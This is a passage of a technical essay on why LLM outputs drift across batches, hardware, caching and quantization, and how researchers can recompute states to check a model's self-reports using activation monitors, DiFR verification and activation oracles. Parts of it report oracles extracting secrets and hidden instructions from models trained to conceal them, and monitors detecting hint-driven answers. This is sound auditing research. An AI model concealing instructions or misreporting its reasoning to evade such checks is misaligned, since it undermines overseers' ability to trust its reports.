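Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the consequence by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. If a program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which is slightly more than halfway from 1 to 1.0078, so it rounds up. If the program instead starts with 0.0016 + 1.0, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again:

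$$(0.0016+0.0027)+1.0\;\to\;1.0078\qquad\qquad(0.0016+1.0)+0.0027\;\to\;1$$

In FP32, both orders give the same result. But FP32 has the same problem on a smaller scale. The sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 differs in its last binary digit depending on the order of addition.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single key or value. If two runs group a sum differently at one layer, any resulting rounding difference enters the residual stream and affects the keys and values of every higher layer at that position. Later positions then read those entries.

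### How other people's requests change the order

A program that always added numbers in the same order would round the same way every time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order varies with which of the processor's parallel threads finishes first. Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. In the post's test, running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave results identical to the last bit. An ordinary run of a language model doesn't use the operations whose order depends on timing.

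The server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size varies. The processor carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. In a large batch, each core has enough work to take its own rows and add up each one from start to finish. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a single sum among them. For example, it could divide a sum of 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and then add the five subtotals. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention all involve sums of this kind.

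In attention, the order of addition can also depend on what is already in the cache. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks for the first and two for the second, with the last block of each only half full. Handling all 128 tokens together takes four full blocks. Recomputing a cache can therefore change the order of addition even on a machine with no other users.

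The server produces the same bits when it receives exactly the same requests in the same arrangement, so this variation isn't strictly random. But it looks random to a user, who doesn't know what other people are sending.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so batching doesn't change the rounding. For attention, this means fixing the size of each group of keys instead of the number of groups. With 1,000 keys, the kernel always uses three groups of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

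Thinking Machines Lab tested these kernels with a 235-billion-weight Qwen model, which answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times by greedy decoding. Ordinary kernels produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. In a separate test with an eight-billion-weight model, the batch-invariant kernels took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem, and describes how the serving program SGLang adopted these kernels.

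Numerical drift can disrupt training when a model learns from its own answers. Typically, one program generates the answers and another reruns the text to calculate how to adjust the weights. The second program's probabilities differ slightly from those that produced the text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. When the two programs' probabilities matched bit for bit, training ran smoothly without the correction.

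### When another user's token takes a place

Batch size affects results only through rounding, so in exact arithmetic each user's results would be independent of everyone else's. But in some mixture-of-experts models, this independence isn't guaranteed even in exact arithmetic.

In mixture-of-experts models, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Some versions limit how many tokens an expert can process at once. If the router assigns too many tokens in a batch to one expert, the surplus tokens skip that expert or go to another. The proof assumed that every part of a layer except attention processes each position separately, and a limit shared between tokens breaks that assumption.

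Suppose the toy model has an expert after its first layer that adds 2 to a token's number but can process only two tokens at a time. If a user sends A = 1, B = 3 to an otherwise empty server, the expert processes both tokens. B's number rises from 4 to 6, and its second-layer cached value is 3. If another user's token is ahead in the queue, the expert processes that token and A, so B's number stays at 4 and its cached value is 2, a difference that higher precision would not remove.

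B's entry then shows that a stranger's text contained a token that was routed to this expert. The limit can also make a rebuilt cache differ from the original even when only one person is using the server. The tokens of a reply reach the expert one at a time as the model writes them, but when the server rebuilds the cache in a single prefill, they all have to share the same limited places.

The available measurements don't isolate this effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one fixed prompt in five different batch arrangements and counted the distinct answers. Over repeated runs, two ordinary Qwen models gave one and two distinct answers, a mixture-of-experts Qwen model gave two, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture of experts, gave 3.8 on average. The models differ in many ways besides their experts, and Verma didn't record which experts the routers chose. Rounding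 could also explain the extra variation, because a slight change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert when two experts' scores are nearly tied.

### How often drift changes the text

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The model that varied most was a version of Qwen trained to write long reasoning. The table shows how much its results varied across the 12 configurations, as standard deviations:

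| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Answer length on AIME 2024 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Answer length on MATH500 | 2,774 tokens | 2,090 tokens | 139 tokens |

The paper's summary describes the BF16 figures for AIME as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must be larger. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. Models that answer without long reasoning varied much less, with a standard deviation in length of 119 to 211 tokens on the same problems.

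On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose keeping the weights in 16 bits to save memory but doing the calculations in FP32, a method they call LayerCast.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (September 2026) compared three generations of Nvidia processors, using three models and four sets of problems with greedy decoding. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the answers differed on at least one pair of processors. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%.

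LayerCast reduces the differences but doesn't remove them. Even in FP32, the margin between the two leading tokens was bit-for-bit equal at only 2% to 4% of positions. For the matrix multiplications that take up most of the computation, Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that add in the same order on every processor. With these kernels, only one problem in all their tests still came out differently. They traced the difference to an attention kernel whose order of addition they hadn't fixed.

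Their study also explains why such small differences matter. Greedy decoding changes its choice only if drift moves the scores of the two leading tokens, relative to each other, by more than the margin between them, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the sentence about the kettle, "stove" is twice as likely as "hob", so the margin is ln 2, or about 0.69. Moving from one processor to another in BF16 typically shifted the margin by 0.063. That would change odds of 2 to 1 to about 2.1 or 1.9 to 1, and the model would still choose "stove". But about 1% of the positions they examined had a margin below 0.1, and a long answer contains many such positions.

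For small shifts, the chance of a flip at any one token is roughly

$$p\approx\tfrac12\,\rho\,|\Delta|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift and $\rho$, which measures how common near-ties are, was between 0.06 and 0.17 in the three models. The chance that an answer of $L$ tokens contains a flip is then $1-(1-p)^L$. If we take $\rho$ as 0.1 and use the typical BF16 shift, this gives 9% for 30 tokens, 33% for 128 and 96% for 1,000. With the typical shift under LayerCast, about 0.00003, it gives roughly 0.15% even for 1,000 tokens. Ten times more precision means about ten times fewer flips, but there is no level of precision, short of identical arithmetic, at which they stop altogether.

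Some apparent drift comes only from a change in the text. The Llama 3.2 template inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days have different tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could produce differences on up to 37.6% of problems. They fixed the date before making the comparisons above.

### Cached and uncached runs

When comparing runs with and without a cache, Qasim and colleagues got the same tokens every time, whereas Chodavarapu and Xu never did. Verma ran a slightly different experiment, turning prefix caching on or off while the program otherwise worked normally.

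| Comparison | Software and hardware | Answer length | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim and colleagues, BF16 | MLX on an Apple M3 Max | 30 tokens | 0 of 6 |
| Chodavarapu and Xu, FP16 | Hugging Face software on an Nvidia H100 | 128 tokens | 31,500 of 31,500 |
| Chodavarapu and Xu, FP32 | The same | 32 tokens | 0 of 1,800 |
| Verma, prefix caching on or off | vLLM | Up to 128 tokens | 30% to 52% |

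The length of the answers explains the exact match much better than precision does, since BF16 is coarser than FP16 and should produce more drift. By the estimate above, six 30-token answers would all stay the same about 57% of the time, even if the drift were as large as between two types of processor. Qasim and colleagues also ran everything on one machine, where drift may well be smaller.

Rebuilt entries matched cached ones exactly, both in their separate check and in *AnchorKV*. This doesn't conflict with drift either, because both programs kept the arithmetic in the same order.

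Verma's results are about what one would expect from drift over 128 tokens. Turning on prefix caching changed the answers to 51.5% of prompts for a Qwen model, 41.5% for a Llama model and 30% for a Mistral model. Verma didn't establish where in the computation the difference arose. Switching between two attention kernels changed 39% to 55% of answers in the same three model families, while repeated runs of the Qwen model with the same kernel differed in under 1%. So the changes seem to come from the choice of software path rather than from variation between runs.

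The changed wording had little effect on correctness. In a larger comparison with three models and five sets of 200 maths questions, prefix caching changed 34% to 47% of the answers, but accuracy changed by an average of only −0.1 to +0.9 points. About 1% to 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right.

Chodavarapu and Xu's result is harder to accept as presented. They attribute the divergence entirely to rounding, mainly because it vanished in FP32. But in the FP16 half of the same comparison, the token flip rate was only about 1%. Even if that rate is per token rather than per answer, about a quarter of the 128-token answers should have stayed the same, and none did.

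Their measurements inside the network support the same conclusion. In Mistral, the residual vectors of the two runs were almost unrelated after a single layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.015, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. Yet the rounding error they measured in a typical sum was 0.036%, which can't turn a vector into an unrelated one within a layer. More likely, the two runs were already processing different tokens by then, or the two programs differed in some way besides rounding. Their FP32 result is better evidence, since with enough precision the cache made no difference to 1,800 short answers.

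They also copied residual vectors from the cached run into the uncached one. This didn't bring the two runs closer, so they concluded that the difference lies in the cache. But an uncached run discards everything after each token and rebuilds it from the text, so the copied vectors would have been gone by the next step whatever caused the difference.

### Quantized caches

To save memory, some programs quantize the cache, which means storing each number in even fewer bits, such as 8 or 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a program usually rounds a group of numbers to 16 evenly spaced levels and stores the group's scale separately.

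Quantizing the weights raises no new problem for the proof, because the quantized weights are also fixed and the text still determines the cache. Several of the models that Qasim and colleagues tested had 4-bit weights, and their keys and values still matched exactly.

A quantized cache is also deterministic if the rounding rule is fixed, but the model computes a different function of the text. That function may depend on more than the rounding rule. During prefill, a program may let tokens read each other's keys and values at full precision and quantize them only for storage. During decoding, each new token has to read the quantized entries. The same token can therefore leave a different entry depending on whether the program processed it during prefill or decoding.

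The toy model shows this with a very crude rule that drops everything after the decimal point. A = 1 has a first-layer value of 0.5, which the program stores as 0. Suppose the model then generates B = 3, whose own value is 1.5. B averages the stored 0 and its own unrounded 1.5, which gives 0.75, so its number becomes 3.75. Its second-layer value is 1.875, stored as 1. Now suppose the server clears the cache and later rebuilds it by running both tokens through prefill. B averages 0.5 and 1.5 at full precision, its number is 4, and its second-layer value is 2:

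| | B generated after A | Both tokens in prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Average that B reads in the first layer | 0.75 | 1 |
| B's number after the first layer | 3.75 | 4 |
| B's stored value, second layer | 1 | 2 |

So the cache depends on the text, the weights, the rounding rule and which tokens the program processed together. A program can avoid the last dependence by quantizing every key and value before any token attends to it, including during prefill. In the toy model, both routes then store 1. Kernels can still introduce rounding differences, and even a tiny one can move a stored number by a whole level if the number is near the boundary between two levels.

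### What drift means for self-access

Ronacher's remark that sending the tokens again won't restore the exact derived state is wrong in exact arithmetic, but on most real servers it is right about the bits. If $x$ is the text, $\theta$ the weights and $s$ a complete record of the kernels, batches and hardware, then for an ordinary model

$$H(\text{cache}\mid x,\theta)>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad H(\text{cache}\mid x,\theta,s)=0$$

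With expert limits, $s$ must also include the other users' tokens. The cache therefore contains some history that isn't in the transcript. Strictly speaking, drift meets the condition for privileged access that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel proposed, because the hidden states carry information that isn't in the text.

If two people have the same conversation, one at night and one at a busy time of day, the differences between their caches reflect how many other requests the server was handling and which kernels it used, not anything more that the model worked out about the conversation. In mixture-of-experts models whose experts have limited capacity, the differences may also reflect text from other users' requests, which isn't a memory of the model's own thinking either.

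Numerical drift doesn't help settle whether a rebuilt cache is a memory or a replica. A rebuilt entry may differ from the original in its last digits, but those digits could also have been different in the original if the server had been busier. Neither value is the true one, and nothing in an entry shows whether it was kept or rebuilt.

The studies above measured only tokens, probabilities and accuracy, so they are no evidence of whether a model could notice drift and report it. It seems unlikely, though. A single rounding in BF16 changes a number by at most 0.4%, which is tiny compared with the vectors that Rubin and colleagues added. The model would also need something to compare the cache entries with, and its own layers round just as coarsely. A direct test would compute two caches for one transcript with different batch sizes, give each to the model under otherwise identical conditions,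 and check whether the caches could be distinguished from the model's answers or by a classifier trained on its states.

Drift can shift probabilities slightly when nothing else has changed, so researchers who compare altered and clean caches need to allow for it. It can't explain the largest effects, though. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. This shifted the margin between "yes" and "no" by about 4.4, or 70 times the typical BF16 shift between processors. Researchers would need repeated clean runs with the same kernels before they could trust an effect of a tenth of a percentage point.

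When drift changes which token the model picks, the new token becomes part of the text. The eight Feynman answers that continued with "New York City" had very different caches from the others after that point, but anyone with the new text can rebuild those caches to within a little drift. The text shows which word the model wrote, but not that rounding decided it. Someone who checks a provider by rerunning the text may find that "Queens" ranks as the most likely continuation instead.

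This limits what a model can truthfully say about close decisions. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and wrote "know". In another run on the same text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and wrote "have". The results differed because a kernel had added some numbers in a different order. If asked in the second run why it wrote "have", the model could correctly say that the two words were close. But any reason based on the sentence's meaning would apply equally to the first run, where it wrote "know".

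## What an outsider can recompute, and how to check a model's account

Anyone with the weights and a complete record of the tokens can rebuild a model's ordinary states to within a little drift. The model therefore has no private information about those states. Its only advantage is that reading the finished results from the cache takes less computation than rebuilding them.

### Three observers

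Suppose three observers try to determine whether a model nearly wrote "hob" after "The kettle is on the". The first has only the transcript, the second has the transcript and the weights, and the third is the model itself at a later token.

| | Transcript only | Full token record and weights | The model at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "hob" | A guess | 0.25, give or take drift | Not stored, so the model has to infer it |
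| Queries, hidden units, last layer | A guess | All of them | Only their traces in later keys and values |
| Computation available | Unlimited, but on the words alone | Unlimited | One pass per token |
| Cost of reaching the earlier states | Out of reach | A rerun of the whole text | Ordinary attention |
| An injected vector that nobody logged | Out of reach | Out of reach | Readable, if it affected the cache |

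For ordinary states, the researcher with the weights can access everything available to the later token, and more. The last row is the only case in which the model has information the researcher lacks.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained something close to the third observer in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* In one task, they asked models whether the writer of a forum post was in the wrong, and included a hint favouring one answer. After the model answered, they asked whether the hint had changed its answer, and switched on a small set of trained weight changes from that point on. This "monitor" could read the existing cache but not alter it. For convenience, they rebuilt the cache by replaying the exact tokens, which gave almost the same results as keeping the original.

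The scores below give the chance that a monitor ranks a random case where the hint changed the answer above a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing:

| What the prediction is based on | Score across four models |
|---|---|
| Original conversation, no training | 0.64–0.80 |
| Original conversation, after training | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words in another chat format, or with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
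| Paraphrased conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the margin between the two answers' scores | 0.92–0.96 |

The models did poorly without training, although their caches held most of the information they needed. In the last row, the outsider has an advantage because a researcher who reruns the text can compute the margin, a single number that is a good predictor. The margin is not available to later tokens, because it comes from the final layer, whose output the program discards.

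The other rows show how much a monitor's performance drops when the record is inexact. The drop was very small when the words were right but the format was wrong, and the original conversation beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. The original helped more when paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour, as we would expect, since the rerun then produces the states behind a different decision.

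### Getting the tokens and the weights

To check a self-report, a researcher first needs the exact tokens that the model processed, including the system text, turn markers, tool descriptions and any hidden reasoning. For many commercial models, the researcher can't get all of these, because the provider returns the reasoning only as a summary or not at all. If the hidden reasoning says "hob would also work", a rerun without it produces different states, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model made up its report.

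The researcher also needs the exact version of the weights that produced the text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so only those companies can rerun a conversation with those models. A provider could in principle prove cryptographically that it ran the model correctly on a text, without revealing the weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such proof system took about half an hour for a single pass through a 13-billion-weight Llama model.

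If the server deleted cache entries during the conversation, the researcher also needs a record of which ones and when. The researcher needs a record of any activation interventions too. Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to a model's residual stream, with a randomly chosen plus or minus sign, and trained monitors to report the sign. The monitors succeeded, although nothing in the text depended on the sign. Someone who replays that text without a log of the signs gets a cache unaffected by the added vector and can't recover the signs.

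### Rerunning the text

*DiFR* measures how closely a rerun can reproduce an honest run. It is meant to check whether a provider serves the model it advertises, but the figures also apply to checking a model's self-reports. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill, which often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation.

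The method also reproduces the random draw. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to each token's score $\ell_i$ and taking the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same random numbers. It then measures how far the provider's token $t$ falls short of the token that the trusted copy would have picked:

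$$\delta=\max_i(\ell_i+Tg_i)-(\ell_t+Tg_t)$$

The scores for "stove" and "hob" can be the logarithms of their probabilities, −0.69 and −1.39. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the random noise generated from the seed adds 0.1 to the first score and 1.0 to the second. The totals are −0.59 and −0.39, so the program should write "hob". If the provider returned "stove", $\delta$ is about 0.2, which is more than three times the typical BF16 shift between processors.

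Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues tested this on answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts. Their honest runs used different processors, different numbers of processors and, in one case, different software. The table shows how often the provider's token was exactly the one the verifier would have picked:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs | 99% | 99% | 95–100% |
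| Cache stored in 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong random seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

These rates are consistent with the finding that most long answers differ between machines. The verifier reads the provider's text at every position, so one mismatch doesn't lead to others.

Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match because the model usually has only one likely next token, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens. For the largest model, 300 tokens were enough to tell 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly (a score of 0.999 on the scale above), while detecting an 8-bit cache took about 3,000. When honest runs from different hardware were pooled, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was still hard to detect after 10,000 tokens.

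A second method compares internal states. The provider multiplies its activations by a random matrix and sends the result as a small "fingerprint", which the verifier compares with one computed from the rerun. This method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, so honest reruns must reproduce the states much more closely than a 4-bit copy does. For a report about "hob", ordinary drift would move the probability from 0.25 to a value between 0.24 and 0.26.

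A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the right model and send matching fingerprints. This follows from the earlier proof, since no cache entry records who wrote a word. An outsider who has the seed can also check each word against the draw. A word that a developer inserted matches only by chance (half the time for "stove"), so several large mismatches would reveal the insertions. The model has no access to this evidence because the seed belongs to the sampling program.

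In practice, the exact text is often harder to reproduce than the arithmetic. In November 2025, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compared five public services running Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy, using greedy decoding. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision model's. Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but both used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

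### Reading the states

A researcher can check some reports without a special tool. For "I nearly wrote hob", they only have to look at the probabilities after the last "the". A report such as "I had settled on the answer before I wrote the explanation" is harder to check, because the researcher has to find the answer in the states at earlier positions. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled states, can do this if they know in advance what to look for.

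Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model they were studying on about a million examples. The copy's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. After the second layer, they scale the activations to the length of the vectors already at the placeholders and add them to the residual stream there. The training questions covered hidden instructions, simple properties such as sentiment, and the words just before or after the place in the text where the activations came from.

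They then applied these oracles to models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, using activations from prompts that didn't contain the secret. When the model was hiding a word for the user to guess, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles often guess wrong, and because nobody trained them to express doubt, they answer even when they have little evidence.

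Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked each question about a secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of the items. A researcher who used such a filter to check self-reports would be unable to judge most of them.

A natural language autoencoder is trained without prepared questions and answers. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training improves the match. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions contain false statements about the input at a rate that doesn't fall with training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and let the tool use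 several layers and positions. They also found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks, including, in their tests, finding out whether a hint had misled the model.

A less obvious error can occur when a tool is able to recover the text from a model's activations, because it can then answer from the text alone and ignore everything else in the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B about facts related to a text, such as a country's currency. It averaged 64% both when it read activations and when it read the text. A Ministral model averaged 61% from activations and 68% from the text. When the reading model had learned a fact that the target model hadn't, it tended to give its own answer, as if the target had learned the fact too.

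### Comparing the state with the report

That error matters most when the researcher compares the tool's output with the self-report. Suppose the model reports that it nearly wrote "hob", and the tool also outputs "hob". If the tool recovered "The kettle is on the" and then guessed the next word, the two agree because both draw on the same knowledge of kitchens. The researcher should therefore give the tool's model the same question with only the text, and give more weight to cases where its answer differs from the tool's output.

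A mismatch between the report and the recomputed state may mean that the report is false, that the tool made a mistake, or that the rerun used the wrong system prompt. Vague reports are hard to check. For example, "I was thinking about kitchens" fits almost any state the model could have had in the middle of that sentence.

If every step succeeds, the researcher learns whether the report was true. Finding out whether it came from self-access requires comparing the model with the first observer over many texts. Suppose the model names the real runner-up in 70 of 100 sentences, and the first observer, another model that has only the transcripts, names it in 68. Then self-access isn't needed to explain most of the correct reports. A wide gap would be stronger evidence of self-access, though the model could still have worked out the runner-up from scratch each time.

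### Do models read their own activations best?

If a model had a special ability to read its own states, it would also be the best tool for the reading step. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, argue that it is. They trained several models to describe what kind of input activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream ("city names", for example). A converter translated the vectors for models that needed one. One score measures agreement with reference descriptions, and the other how well a description of a full activation predicts where in a text the model's states line up with it:

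| Model that gives the description | Agreement with reference | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, converter trained from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, converter first trained to align the two models | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li, Guo and colleagues call the advantage over Qwen and the larger Llama "privileged access". Karvonen, Chua and colleagues cite this result but didn't test it, because they trained each oracle only on activations from its own base model.

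A shared representational format might explain the advantage just as well. A model would then read these vectors well because they represent the same things with the same directions it uses, whichever model produced them. That wouldn't be introspection by the standard of *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which requires a model to represent its own state as a state.

The table mostly supports this explanation. Llama 3 8B is an earlier release with different weights, and it described the newer model as well as the newer model described itself. Aligning the formats first also recovered much of the performance that the 70-billion-weight model had lost. Li, Guo and colleagues link performance to how similar the two models' activations are.

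*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) took the conversion further by training an adapter to turn one model's activations into inputs for another. With it, Qwen3-4B answered questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a model twice its size, almost as well as Llama did, with a word-overlap score of 0.274 against Llama's 0.286. Qwen matched Llama on classification and summaries but did worse at retrieving facts. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral on Llama's activations without such an adapter, it scored at most 20% on any of their six question sets, while Llama scored between 41% and 84%.

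A shared format can't fully explain a model's advantage in explaining itself, though. In another test, Li, Guo and colleagues asked models how a target model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The explaining model read only text, so it didn't have to interpret another model's vectors. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself in 83.4% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, was right in 58.1%. Self-simulation could produce this gap, because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint.

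Later results on predicting behaviour disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own answers and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models do have an advantage in explaining themselves. Its models were trained on a fixed set of explanations of an earlier model's behaviour, but their explanations came to fit their own current behaviour better than the earlier model's. A second model trained to explain the first also did worse than the first did at explaining itself. Self-simulation might account for these results, but memorised facts about the earlier model can't.
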